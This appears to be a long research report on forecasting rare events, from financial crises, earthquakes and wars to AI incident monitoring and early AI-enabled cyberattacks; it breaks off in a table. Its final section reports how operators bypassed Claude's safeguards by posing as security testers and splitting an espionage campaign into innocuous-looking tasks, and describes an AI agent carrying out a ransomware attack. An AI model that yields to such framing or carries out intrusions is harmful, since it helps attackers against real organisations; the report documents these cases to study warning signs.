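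Fast growth in debt is a much better warning when share prices are also rising fast. Earlier studies looked mainly at credit alone and found only modest predictability. Greenwood and colleagues also find this for credit alone. In their data, a one-standard-deviation increase in private debt relative to GDP raises the chance of a crisis within three years by only about 5 percentage points. In the household red zone, the chance of a crisis within three years is 37%.

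When the business red zone correctly signals a crisis, it first does so 2.9 years ahead on average. In the meantime the economy looks healthy. No country in the sample had a severe recession in the first year after a business red zone, but 40% had one within four years. A forecaster who assumed conditions would stay the same would have looked right for a year or more.

The red zone is a less powerful signal than the figure of 45% suggests. *Predictable Financial Crises?* (Greenwood 2024) gives the full counts for business lending. A crisis began within three years of 151 country-years, and 34 of these (23%) were in the red zone. Of the 1,107 country-years with no crisis in the next three years, 41 (4%) were. Being in the red zone therefore multiplies the odds of a crisis by about six, compared with eight for the invented detector in the earlier Bayes' rule example. The probability still reaches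 45% because the three-year base rate is already 12%. The AUCs of the financial indicators, 0.74 to 0.77, are slightly lower than the 0.79 that Mueller and Rauh obtained for hard onsets.

The red zones also miss many crises. Of the 50 crises in the sample, 32 came within three years of a red zone of either kind. A looser "yellow zone" caught 41, but a crisis followed only 20% of its alarms. Seven of the nine crises that the yellow zone missed came soon after an earlier crisis, as in Japan in 1997 and 2001. For war, by contrast, relapses are easier to predict. A country that has just been through a banking crisis is unlikely to be in a lending boom, so an indicator of booms cannot detect its risk of relapse. Greenwood and colleagues suggest looking for different indicators for such cases.

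These results rely partly on hindsight, because the cutoffs for fast growth come from the whole period. When the researchers used only data available at the time, the increase in three-year risk was 34 percentage points instead of 38 for businesses, and 24 instead of 30 for households. The findings also hold if the data stop in 2000, before the global financial crisis. However, red-zone years often occur consecutively and many of the crises began in 2007 or 2008, so the 75 red-zone observations for business lending provide far fewer than 75 independent tests.

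*Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis* (Rose and Spiegel, 2009) reached a much more sceptical conclusion. Rose and Spiegel measured how badly 107 countries fared in 2008 by combining changes in GDP, share prices, exchange rates and credit ratings. They then tested whether more than sixty possible causes, all measured in 2006 or earlier, could explain the differences. Only the size of the earlier rise in share prices robustly predicted how badly a country fared. House prices and the quality of regulation, which many economists had blamed for the crisis, did not. An update, *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the Crisis* (Rose and Spiegel, 2011), again found few clear and reliable indicators, although countries with current account surpluses seemed better protected.

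Rose and Spiegel regarded explaining which countries suffered most as the easy part of early warning, since they already knew that there had been a crisis. They inferred that predicting the timing as well would be harder still, but that does not follow if a crisis spreads from one country to another, a possibility they mention but did not model. In 2007 Germany was nowhere near either red zone, but about a third of the countries in the sample were in each. When Greenwood and colleagues added the share of countries in each zone to their model, Germany's estimated risk of a crisis within three years was 37%, and a crisis began there in 2008. An indicator can thus show that the financial system as a whole is fragile without showing which countries will suffer most. On this reading the two studies are compatible, and the one predictor that Rose and Spiegel found robust is also one of the two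 conditions that define the business red zone.

### Events that trigger further events

Some events make others more likely. An earthquake shifts stress onto nearby faults, and a killing may provoke a reprisal. Statisticians describe such processes with the Hawkes model, also called the self-exciting model, in which the rate of events at time *t* is

λ(*t*) = μ + Σ φ(*t* − *tᵢ*).

Here μ is the background rate of events that occur without any trigger. The sum runs over all past events, and φ is the amount that an event at time *tᵢ* still adds to the risk at time *t*. This amount usually fades over time.

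The total area under φ is the branching ratio *n*, the average number of events that each event triggers directly. *Effective Measure of Endogeneity for the Autoregressive Conditional Duration Point Processes* (2013) derives the share of triggered events by counting generations. Background events occur at rate μ. They trigger a first generation at rate μ*n*, which triggers a second at rate μ*n*², and so on. If *n* is less than 1, the total is

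μ + μ*n* + μ*n*² + … = μ/(1 − *n*),

and the share of background events is 1 − *n*. If each event triggers 0.9 others on average, 90% of events are therefore triggered and 10% are background events. At *n* = 1 the process is critical, and above 1 it can grow without limit.

Past events help to forecast the 90%, because the rate jumps after each event and then declines, but they cannot be used to predict when the next background event will occur. In the simplest version of the model, the background rate is constant, so these events arrive at random and a forecaster can know only how often they happen on average. Each background event starts a new cluster, so these events are the onsets. A forecaster with a perfect model could therefore score very well over all events and still be unable to anticipate the start of any cluster.

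Seismology is the standard example. The US Geological Survey's *The Past Holds the Key to the Future of Aftershock Forecasting* (2018) states that no one can predict earthquakes, but that people can fairly safely expect aftershocks after a large one. The agency automatically issues its first aftershock forecast about 20 minutes after the main earthquake, according to Cal OES's *California Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council Meeting Presentation Aftershock and Foreshock Probabilities*. Scientists can give only the probability that a main earthquake will occur within a large area, usually over several decades, according to the American Geosciences Institute.

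Smaller earthquakes sometimes precede large ones, but seismologists can identify them as foreshocks only after the larger one strikes. In March 2011 a magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck off Japan, and two days later one of magnitude 9.1 caused the tsunami. Seismologists had classed the first as the main earthquake until the second struck. The USGS notes that only a small fraction of earthquakes are followed by a larger one, so an agency that treated every earthquake as a foreshock would nearly always be wrong.

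Helmstetter and Sornette, in *Predictability in the ETAS Model of Interacting Triggered Seismicity*, measured how well earthquakes could be predicted if seismologists knew the process exactly. They simulated earthquake catalogues with a version of the Hawkes model in which larger earthquakes trigger more aftershocks, then made forecasts using the same model and the correct parameters, so every error was due to chance. With alarms covering 1% of the time, they caught about 21% of earthquakes above magnitude 6, compared with 1% for random alarms. The advantage shrank quickly when they tried to catch more, because a significant fraction of the earthquakes had no connection with earlier ones. Their forecasts ignored location, so a model that included it could do better, but no model of this kind could remove the randomness.

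Real earthquakes may have warning signs that such a model leaves out. Helmstetter and Sornette also describe M8, an algorithm that raises an alarm when several patterns in smaller earthquakes become unusual. By July 2002 it had predicted 15 of the 25 earthquakes of magnitude 7.5 or more since its formal test began in 1991. The share of events it predicts is usually three to ten times the share of time it spends on alert. But in its first forward test, up to 1995, it did no better than reshuffled alarms. Alarms that cover large areas for long periods are also of limited use to a city deciding whether to evacuate.

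Wars after recent fighting resemble aftershocks, and the high risk of relapse that Mueller and Rauh measured fits a self-exciting process. But clustering alone does not prove that one event triggers another. A heatwave can cause a month of forest fires, none of which started any of the others. *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* (2026) shows that the overall rate of events cannot distinguish a temporary rise in triggering from a temporary rise in the background rate. Analysts who assume a constant background rate when it has risen overestimate the branching ratio, and may even conclude that the process is close to running out of control. The paper therefore fits both explanations with the same number of parameters and compares how well they account for the data. The answer affects what to monitor, because each event is a warning if events trigger one another, but if a heatwave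 is responsible, the weather forecast gives earlier notice than a count of fires.

### Recovery that slows before a tipping point

A system can lose its stability gradually and then change state abruptly. A lake that receives more and more fertiliser from farmland may stay clear for years and then turn green within a season. Before some of these abrupt changes, known as tipping points, the system recovers more slowly from small disturbances, an effect called critical slowing down. The system behaves like a ball in a bowl that is becoming shallower. After each push, the ball rolls further and takes longer to return.

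In the simplest model, a quantity *x* returns to its normal level at rate *k* while random disturbances of constant size push it around:

d*x* = −*kx* d*t* + σ d*W*,

where σ is the size of the disturbances and d*W* stands for random noise. Two statistics then depend on *k*. The autocorrelation, which measures how closely each reading resembles the previous one, is e^(−*k*) over one time step. The variance, which measures how widely the readings spread, is σ²/(2*k*). With σ = 1, the values are:

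| Recovery rate *k* | Time steps to recover halfway | Autocorrelation | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.61 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 0.90 | 5 |

As *k* falls from 1 to 0.1, autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.90 and the variance grows tenfold, while the average of *x* stays the same. An observer could in principle detect the danger from these changes without knowing its cause or where the tipping point lies, which makes the method attractive for systems that have never tipped before.

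Marten Scheffer and colleagues brought the idea to a wide audience in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009), a review that covers ecosystems, climate, medicine and finance. Stephen Carpenter and colleagues later tested it on a whole lake in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011). They gradually added predatory fish over three years and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared in the altered lake more than a year before its food web had finished changing. Unlike most forecasters, the researchers knew which system was being pushed and in which direction.

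The statistics are also hard to measure when they matter most. At an autocorrelation of 0.90, 100 successive readings are so alike that they carry about as much information about the variance as ten independent ones. A monitor needs frequent measurements over a long period during which nothing else changes. If the disturbances grow, for example, the variance rises even though the system is no less stable.

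A sudden shock gives no such sign. Suppose that *k* stays at 1 and a single exceptional storm pushes the system into a new state. Autocorrelation and variance remain at their usual values until the storm arrives, because the system was never losing stability. Scheffer and colleagues acknowledge that the method, which detects slow changes in the system, cannot detect an outside shock in advance.

Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings found that shocks can also make the method look more reliable than it is. In *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (2012), they simulated systems whose stability never declined and which changed state purely by chance. When they selected only the runs that ended in such a change, the usual statistics often showed apparent warning signs beforehand, because a run of chance shocks that pushes a system into a new state also looks like slowing recovery. Studies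 that search the records of past collapses for warning signs therefore find too many. Boettiger and Hastings point out that repeated experiments avoid this error, because researchers also see the systems that did not collapse.

Where scientists know what makes a system unstable, they can often measure the cause directly. *Saving Human Lives* (Helbing, Brockmann and colleagues, 2014) describes this for crowd disasters, many of which result from density rather than panic. At two to four people per square metre, crowds tend to move in stop-and-go waves. At about four to seven, bodies press against each other and transmit forces that can knock people down even when no one means to push. Organisers can measure the density or watch for the waves, which are visible to the naked eye. More obvious signs, such as people falling or calling for help, usually leave too little time to respond.

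### Opponents who hide their intentions

Unlike lakes and fault lines, people preparing for war often conceal information. Erik Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) argues that this makes the outbreak of war unpredictable in principle. The argument builds on the political scientist James Fearon's bargaining theory of war.

Suppose two countries dispute a territory. If they fight, country A has a 60% chance of winning all of it, and each side loses the equivalent of 10% of the territory's value by fighting. War is then worth 50% of the territory to A and 30% to B, so any settlement that gives A between 50% and 70% is better for both. Now suppose A buys new weapons and its chance of winning rises to 80%. If B can see the weapons, the acceptable range rises to 70–90%, and both sides still have good reason to settle.

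In this theory, war breaks out when one side misjudges the other. Country B may not know how strong A is or how much A is willing to suffer, and A cannot convince B just by saying so, because a weak country would also claim to be strong. If B thinks A is bluffing, it may refuse an offer it should have accepted. B can usually observe anything a forecaster can, and will already have taken it into account. Whether war breaks out therefore depends on information that at least one side lacks, and an outside forecaster is unlikely to have it. In a statistical model, this information ends up in the error term, the part the predictors do not explain.

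Most of the international crises in Rao's data stopped short of full-scale war, so observers can see many dangerous disputes but have trouble telling which will escalate. Before the war of October 1973, Israel could see Egyptian forces gathering at the Suez Canal, but Egypt hid its intention to attack by presenting the movements as an exercise.

The argument concerns what happens once two sides are bargaining, so it still allows forecasts of which countries will have something to fight over. Fearon also described wars that begin even though neither side has secrets, for example when a rising power cannot credibly promise not to exploit its strength later. The newspaper model's performance on hard onsets shows that some public information precedes violence, perhaps because rebels and governments are worse at reading each other than the theory assumes.

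In *Predicting armed conflict* (2017), Lars-Erik Cederman and Nils Weidmann accept that forecasts can be useful over short periods and limited areas, but doubt that more data and computing power will make rare outbreaks predictable in detail. Automated searches of news and social media may pick up rising tension without showing when or where it will turn into war. Political actors also break old rules and invent new ones, so patterns from past conflicts may not hold in future ones.

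### Causes that change

*A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, by Goldstone, Bates and colleagues (2010), presents one of the most successful models of political crises. It covers civil wars, collapses of democracy, state failures and mass killings by governments from 1955 to 2003. The study compared each of 117 onsets with three stable countries from the same region and year, using data from two years before the event. The model used only four predictors: the type of political regime, infant mortality, armed conflict in at least four neighbouring countries, and state discrimination against a minority. It correctly classified just over 80% of both the onsets and the stable cases.

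Regime type mattered most. The odds of a crisis were about 37 times as high in partial democracies with bitterly divided factions as in full autocracies. Goldstone and colleagues had expected to need a complex model, but adding economic and ethnic variables or using neural networks did not substantially improve the predictions.

They also tested the model on 1995 to 2004, re-estimating it each year with only earlier data. Of the 21 onsets in that period, 18 occurred in countries that the model had placed in the riskiest fifth two years before. That fifth also contained 233 country-years with no onset, so about 7% of the country-years it flagged were correct, compared with a base rate of 1.7%. This is a useful gain, but much smaller than readers might infer from "over 80% accuracy".

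The predictors also change slowly. Accuracy was still 75% when Goldstone and colleagues used data from four years before the event, and the estimated effect of each predictor hardly changed. About half of the countries that entered the riskiest tenth had a crisis within five years. The model therefore appears better at identifying vulnerable countries than at predicting when a crisis will begin.

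In *The Future is a Moving Target*, Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) found that the predictive power of the instability model tested by Goldstone and colleagues varied a great deal over time. It peaked in 1995 to 2004, the same period that Goldstone and colleagues had used for their test, and was relatively poor afterwards. The Arab uprisings, which broke out in autocracies that the model had rated fairly safe, do not explain all of the decline. Models of non-violent uprisings and of armed conflict had similar problems. Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the causes of instability change over time.

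Part of the decline may come from how the predictors were chosen. The original test re-estimated the weights using only earlier data, but 17 of the 21 onsets had been in the dataset that Goldstone and colleagues used to choose the four predictors. This would favour the model in the period when it did best. The test was also small, so 18 hits out of 21 is compatible with a true hit rate anywhere from about 65% to 95%. Still, the choice of predictors and luck are unlikely to account for similar declines in several different models.

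Causes can also change because people respond to them. Greenwood points out that if regulators make banks hold more capital and restrain lending in booms, they may prevent crises and so weaken a statistical link between booms and crises that has held for sixty years. Lending may also move from banks to private funds that borrow less themselves, which could make the same growth in debt less dangerous.

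### Too many possible origins

Epidemics usually give warning once they are under way, because each infection leads to others and doctors can count them. The first infection is harder to predict, because a new human virus may come from any of a huge number of animal viruses, almost none of which will ever cause an outbreak in people.

In 2018 Dennis Carroll and colleagues proposed to find most undiscovered animal viruses of concern in advance. *The Global Virome Project* estimated that mammals and birds carry about 1.67 million undiscovered viruses from the relevant families, of which between 631,000 and 827,000 might be able to infect humans. The project would collect and sequence the majority over ten years for about $1.2 billion.

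In *Pandemics: spend on surveillance, not prediction* (2018), Edward Holmes, Andrew Rambaut and Kristian Andersen objected to cataloguing viruses to predict pandemics. Scientists know of only about 250 viruses that infect humans, and few of those have caused major epidemics, so researchers have very few examples from which to learn what makes a virus dangerous. They also cannot tell from a genetic sequence alone whether a virus will spread between people. Viruses keep evolving, so a catalogue would soon be out of date. Holmes and colleagues preferred to monitor people where they have close contact with animals, and to sequence any unusual infection quickly.

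The rarity of pandemic viruses supports them on the narrow question of prediction. Suppose 700,000 animal viruses could infect humans and one of them will cause the next pandemic. A laboratory test that was certain to flag that virus and wrongly flagged only 1% of the rest would still flag about 7,000 viruses. No such test exists, and one would be very hard to validate because there have been so few pandemics.

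People who search for viruses reply that their work is worthwhile even if it doesn't identify the next pandemic virus. A catalogue of viruses could show surveillance teams which animals and regions carry the most worrying families. It could also help laboratories develop tests, drugs and vaccines that work against a whole family. This is a reasonable case for preparation, but it is no longer a claim that the work can give warning before a particular onset.

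Disease surveillance is meant to detect an outbreak while it is small, which gives warning of the epidemic that might follow, but it does not predict the first infection. Earthquake early-warning systems work similarly. They detect an earthquake just after it begins and rapidly send out warnings, according to the American Geosciences Institute. In both cases, the lead time depends on how long the event takes to grow or spread after it starts. That may be weeks for an epidemic, but people near an earthquake may have only seconds.

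### Conditions that favour warning

Early warning is more likely when the event has a visible build-up, there are many past cases to learn from, the causes stay the same over time, and no one has a reason to hide the signal. The table applies these four conditions to the main examples.

| Onset | Visible build-up | Many past cases | Stable causes | No reason to hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aftershock | Yes, the main earthquake | Yes | Yes | Yes |
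| Financial crisis after a boom | Yes, over years | Some (50 in the main study) | Partly | Mostly, since credit totals are public |
| Large earthquake | Not reliably | Some | Yes | Yes |
| War after a long peace | Sometimes, in the news | Few | No | No |
| First human case of a new pandemic virus | Rarely | Few | Unclear | Yes, for the virus |

One missing condition can prevent useful warning. Large earthquakes have stable causes that nobody conceals, but they have no reliable build-up, so decades of records yield little more than a long-run rate. Forecasters also don't always know in advance that a condition is missing. They usually know when past cases are few, but they may discover that the causes have changed only after the indicator has missed an event.

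Having many past cases can partly make up for a weak build-up, because researchers can find patterns too faint to see in a handful of events. A clear build-up can also partly make up for a lack of past cases if scientists understand the mechanism. For example, crowd managers can act on rising density at a festival that has never had an accident, because the physics of crowded bodies is the same everywhere. Without past cases or a well-understood mechanism, a forecaster may see a measurement rise and be unable to tell whether it signals an onset.

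## What carries over from conflict data to AI incidents

Forecasters have no past cases of the most serious AI events, and they understand the mechanisms that could cause them less well than they understand the physics of a crowd. But they can run experiments on AI systems, which nobody can do with a country. How far the lessons of conflict forecasting apply to AI depends on which of these differences matters more.

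### Countries and AI systems

| | War | AI incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Past cases | 2,112 onsets in Mueller and Rauh's data | Thousands of incidents, but few or none of the gravest kinds |
| Unit | The country | A model, a product, a conversation or a mile driven |
| Record | Decades | A few years for chatbots and agents |
| Pace of change | Mostly slow | New models every few months |
| Experiments | None | Repeated tests before release |
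| Secrecy | Governments and rebels hide their plans | Attackers hide their attempts, and companies may hide failures |

Conflict researchers can calculate a base rate because they have agreed on what to count, which AI researchers have not done. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) asks whether a failure that recurs is one incident or many, and how to count harm from one model that affects many people. A chatbot that gives the same dangerous advice to a thousand users could count as one incident or a thousand, and the base rate would change accordingly.

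AI systems also change much faster than countries. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) classified AI products from Product Hunt, a website where companies announce new software. Autonomous agents made up 1% of the products from May 2023 to October 2024, but 18% of those added between November 2024 and June 2026. Anyone who fitted an indicator to the earlier products would have had almost no data on agents.

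Another difference is that many AI products are built on the same few models. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, estimates that three providers supply the models for more than 80% of deployments. One defect can therefore cause incidents at many companies at once. A forecaster learns little more from a hundred such incidents than from one, because they all have the same cause.

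The main advantage AI developers have over conflict researchers is that they can run experiments. A developer can run copies of a model thousands of times, change one condition and compare the results. Developers also see the runs in which nothing went wrong, which avoids the error that Boettiger and Hastings found in studies of past collapses. But Sidhu and colleagues point out that tests before release cover the failures people anticipate, while real use brings new attacks and unexpected uses. A test also measures the failure rate only under test conditions, so to forecast incidents, the developer needs to know how often those conditions arise in real use.

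### How incident databases are built

Most public evidence on AI incidents comes from the press. Volunteers send news articles to the AI Incident Database, and its editors decide which ones describe an incident. The database had 1,460 incidents when Mengesha, Owen and colleagues examined it for *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026). 123 named contributors had made 84% of the submissions, so the record depends heavily on what a small group of people happen to read.

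The other large database belongs to the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service scans more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents (which caused harm), hazards (which plausibly could have) and unrelated news. Articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to become a separate entry, so coverage of a lawsuit months later can make one incident look like two. The OECD also changed its classification method in November 2024 and is still relabelling older entries, so until it finishes, a jump in the counts at that date may reflect the new method.

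Before a harm enters either database, someone has to notice it, recognise that AI was involved, make a record and report it. The report then has to be picked up and accepted as fitting the database's definition. The shares of cases that pass each of these six stages multiply. If 90% of cases of one kind of harm pass each stage and 50% of another kind do, 53% of the first kind reach the database and fewer than 2% of the second. The first kind would appear about 34 times as common in the database even if both were equally frequent.

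Incident databases are most likely to miss slow and private harms. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that emotional dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event to report, unlike an alarming case that goes to court. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, adds that media-based databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. Collecting cases from social media also leaves gaps. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) gathers reports of deceptive AI behaviour from posts on X, and its cases lean towards behaviour dramatic enough for a technically skilled user to post about.

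Reports also arrive late. For self-driving cars, the average delay between an incident and its report in the AI Incident Database was 170 days. The latest months in a database therefore tend to show fewer incidents than occurred, which is a serious defect in an early-warning indicator.

### Incidents and use

Even a complete list of incidents would not show whether AI was becoming more dangerous, because use is growing too. Suppose a service causes 100 incidents in 10 million uses one year and 200 incidents in 30 million uses the next. Incidents have doubled, but the rate has fallen by a third, from 10 to 6.7 per million uses.

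Each use is now safer, but there are twice as many incidents. For a first occurrence, the total risk across all uses matters more than the risk per use. Suppose the service also had a 1% chance of a catastrophic failure in the first year. If the rate of such failures per use also fell by a third, the chance in the second year would be about 2%.

Trout and colleagues tried to measure the real trend in advanced AI incidents from 2023 to 2025. They built an index of incidents from database entries, lawsuits and companies' own moderation reports, and an index of use from user numbers, computing volume and business spending. Incidents rose 3.8-fold and use 19-fold, so incidents relative to use fell by about 80%. This ratio also fell in 44 of the 45 versions that left out one or two data sources. However, the incident index has only three annual values and mixes actual harm with attempts that companies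 blocked. The ratio also does not account for severity, and Trout and colleagues think the worst incidents are becoming more serious. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which has an interest in showing that the risk is manageable.

### Sorting trends by harm and exposure

Mengesha and colleagues borrow from epidemiology, which has long had to distinguish a disease that is becoming more harmful from one that is reaching more people. They estimate total harm *H* and exposure *E* in two periods and calculate

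change in harm per exposure = ln(*H*₂/*H*₁) − ln(*E*₂/*E*₁).

A negative result means that each use has become safer. Together with the trend in exposure, it gives one of four labels:

| | Harm per exposure falling | Harm per exposure rising |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure falling | Receding | Concentrating |

If the data are too poor to show the direction of either trend, the label is "unclassifiable".

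The method works best for self-driving cars, because US regulators require companies to report crashes. There were 537 crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, while the estimated distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles. Crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to 5.4, so the label is "mitigating", with an estimated probability of 91%.

Their main case is much less certain. It concerns the share of conversations in which a US user tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages them or fails to discourage them. Nobody has a full count, so Mengesha and colleagues extrapolated from figures OpenAI published about ChatGPT. They estimate that conversations in which users disclosed such thoughts or behavior rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and harmful responses from 2.4 million to 4 million, so the harmful share fell from 60% to about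 a third. Over the same period, matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 to 12, which would have suggested a rapidly worsening problem. Because the harm estimates could be wrong by a factor of two, the method gives "mitigating" a probability of only 59%.

Three other cases were unclassifiable: AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms, deepfake investment scams, and wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors. Attackers do not report their failed attempts, so nobody knows the exposure. Hidden information also makes wars hard to predict, and here it affects the incidents that a warning system for misuse would need to measure.

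The method cannot be used for an event that has never happened. If there was no harm in the first period, *H*₁ is zero and the formula is undefined. The team's software for searching incident databases also does not report a trend if it finds fewer than three matching incidents in either period. Mengesha and colleagues state that applying the framework "will not identify emergent harm mechanisms".

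### Background levels and surges

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, borrow another practice from disease control: separating an illness's steady background level from its outbreaks. They define six phases for a type of incident. The first four are absent from the record, rare, expanding rapidly, and endemic (steadily common). Effective controls can then bring about the last two, in which the problem declines and eventually becomes rare again.

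Their method first tries to correct the counts for reporting delay, growth in use and media attention. Correcting for delay is simple in principle. If 60% of incidents normally reach a database within a month, and the database has six from last month so far, the best estimate of the true number is 6/0.6, or 10.

Abraham and colleagues checked the results for self-driving cars against the collision reports that California requires from companies testing such cars. From January 2019 to February 2025, the correlation between the monthly counts of self-driving car incidents in the AI Incident Database and of California collision reports was only 0.12. The phases calculated from the two records matched in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance. The database had no self-driving car incidents in more than half of the months, although California received at least one collision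 report every month.

Many of those collisions were presumably too minor to make the news. But the press record could also move in the wrong direction. When the robotaxi company Cruise suspended its operations in October 2023, its collisions fell to almost zero, while incidents in the database increased. A government relying on the press record would have seen the risk appear to rise just after Cruise took its cars off the road.

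Abraham and colleagues conclude that a panel of experts should interpret the data instead of leaving the decision to a formula. They show how an expert could pick out the main changes in California from the database alone. This is plausible, but they already knew the history and had seen the official collision data, so their example does not test how well a panel would do in real time.

Deepfakes have no official record to compare with. The team used 296 incidents from 2017 to 2025, with the popularity of deepfake software on the code-sharing site GitHub as a stand-in for exposure. After the adjustments, they found a lasting shift to a higher level in March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged. The calculation used data up to September 2025, so it does not show that anyone could have detected the shift at the time, when the database was still receiving almost no deepfake incidents.

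The forecasts are also of limited use for predicting surges. For self-driving cars, the model predicted 0.8 incidents in each of the next twelve months, close to the long-run average. That may be a sensible estimate of the background level, but it doesn't show when the next surge will begin. Abraham and colleagues considered the Hawkes model, in which events trigger further events, but had too few incidents to fit it reliably.

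A type of event with no entries goes into a phase called "No Evidenced Occurrence". The paper rightly warns that such an event may still have happened. Correcting for delay cannot reveal an unseen type of event, because dividing a count of zero by 0.6 still gives zero.

### Old incidents and new products

RiskLens looks for past incidents that a new product might repeat. Tang and colleagues took 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC, another public repository, and described each incident and product by eight features, such as the technology, the field of use and the scale of operation. The system ranks incidents by how many features they share with the product and how similar the written descriptions are. For a digital wallet, it suggested a privacy breach at the chatbot company Character AI that exposed users' conversations and account information. A designer looking only at financial products might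 have missed this incident.

The evaluation compared these suggestions with a ranking based on text similarity alone. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, preferred RiskLens in 86% of comparisons, and in 85% for products from the twenty months after the training data ended. GPT-4o had also supplied the relevance ratings used to train the system, so it may have favoured suggestions that matched its earlier ratings. A human rater who checked 50 comparisons agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them.

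These figures measure how relevant an incident seems, not whether it later happened to the product. To test RiskLens as a warning system, researchers would have to follow the products and record which of the suggested incidents occurred. RiskLens could still be useful for anticipating onsets, such as a company's first data leak. But it can rank only documented incidents, so it cannot suggest a kind of incident that has never happened anywhere.

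### Which AI questions resemble persistence

| Question | Counterpart in conflict forecasting | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Will deepfakes and AI-enabled fraud continue next year? | Persistence | Incident counts, adjusted for use and reporting |
| Will a new chatbot leak private data, as others have? | Onset | Incidents in similar products |
| Will someone use AI to cause mass casualties? | First occurrence | Laboratory tests and less serious misuse |
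| Will humans permanently lose control of an AI system? | First occurrence | Laboratory tests and lesser breaches |

Capability thresholds fit this scheme less neatly, because a developer can test a model's abilities directly before releasing it.

Existing forecasts mostly address the first row. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (2025) extrapolated the OECD's monthly counts, which had peaked at 844 in early 2024. In its worst case, the count exceeded 2,500 a month by 2030, and in its best case, it fell below the level at the time. That range may help a regulator plan its staffing, but a total doesn't show whether any of the incidents will be of a new kind. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* divides coverage into 14 themes and finds that some are taking up a growing share, some a shrinking share, and others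 come and go. Because these are shares of media coverage, a theme's share can shrink while its incidents increase.

The arithmetic of rare events applies to AI directly, but the claim that incident records will predict the continuation of known harms better than the start of new ones rests on an analogy with war. None of the three incident-monitoring methods has been tested on that difference. The analogy may also be too optimistic, since even wars whose onset is hard to predict have precedents in other countries, while a new kind of AI harm may have none.

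Evidence that laboratory tests predict real incidents would weaken the analogy, because conflict researchers have no comparable tests. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers use test scores to set prices while claims data are scarce. If models with worse scores later caused more incidents per use, developers would have a tested indicator for at least the common harms. It would work for the most serious events only if they had the same causes. Abraham and colleagues suggest that serious incidents may follow milder ones, and a record of near misses could help show whether they do. Aviation and other high-risk industries keep such records, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for AI.

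## First cases of AI misuse

As far as anyone knows, nobody has used AI to cause mass casualties, so there is no way to check how well a warning would have worked. Cyberattacks offer some evidence. Since 2025, spies and criminals have used AI in several ways that investigators had not seen before, and researchers can look for earlier warning signs in each case.

### Three new kinds of cyberattack

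In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool that can run commands by itself, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work, such as mapping networks, finding weaknesses, writing code to exploit them and sorting the stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, while a human operator spent two to ten minutes.

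The operators got around Claude's safety training by posing as employees of security firms running defensive tests and by splitting the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. Anthropic noticed the activity because it went on for so long, and then needed ten days to work out its full extent. Anthropic's account gives no starting date, so the delay before detection is unknown.

The next case is a zero-day exploit, a program that attacks a flaw the software's makers do not yet know about. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (11 May 2026) describes the first such exploit that Google believes criminals developed with AI. It bypassed two-factor login in a popular open-source tool for administering computer systems. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the criminals planned to attack many targets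 at once, but their own errors probably hindered them. Google told the software's makers about the flaw, and a patch followed.

In July 2026 the cloud security company Sysdig described a ransomware attack, in which the attacker encrypts a victim's data and demands payment to unlock it. Sysdig named the operation JadePuffer and reported that an AI agent had done all the technical work, including fixing a failed login in 31 seconds. The agent got in through a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and moved on to a database server. There it encrypted more than 1,300 configuration records and left a ransom note it had written.

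### What came before them

Each attack had a recognisable forerunner. In June 2025 Anthropic identified an attacker who used Claude to break into networks but directed the work closely. Anthropic called this "vibe hacking" and made the case public on 27 August. The next day New York University's engineering school published an article on research showing that language models could carry out complete ransomware attacks on their own. Piracy Monitor's *Anthropic AI attacked by autonomous AI platform* lists the article as further reading on the espionage case.

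Several related signs came before the zero-day exploit. Anthropic's espionage report described Claude finding and exploiting weaknesses in live systems. Google observed a suspected Chinese group asking its Gemini model for help at several stages of an intrusion. Larsen's *AI-Enabled Malware Is No Longer Theoretical* reported that Google's threat team had found malware that calls on a language model while it runs. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) noted that evidence of AI use in real cyberattacks was growing. It also reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier.

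The table shows the closest public sign before each case. The lead times are upper limits because they end at the date of detection or publication, which came after the attacks began.

| Case | Closest public sign | Did it name the kind of attack? | Longest possible lead time | When the case came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage largely run by AI | Human-directed intrusions with Claude, August 2025 | Partly | Just under three weeks | During the campaign |
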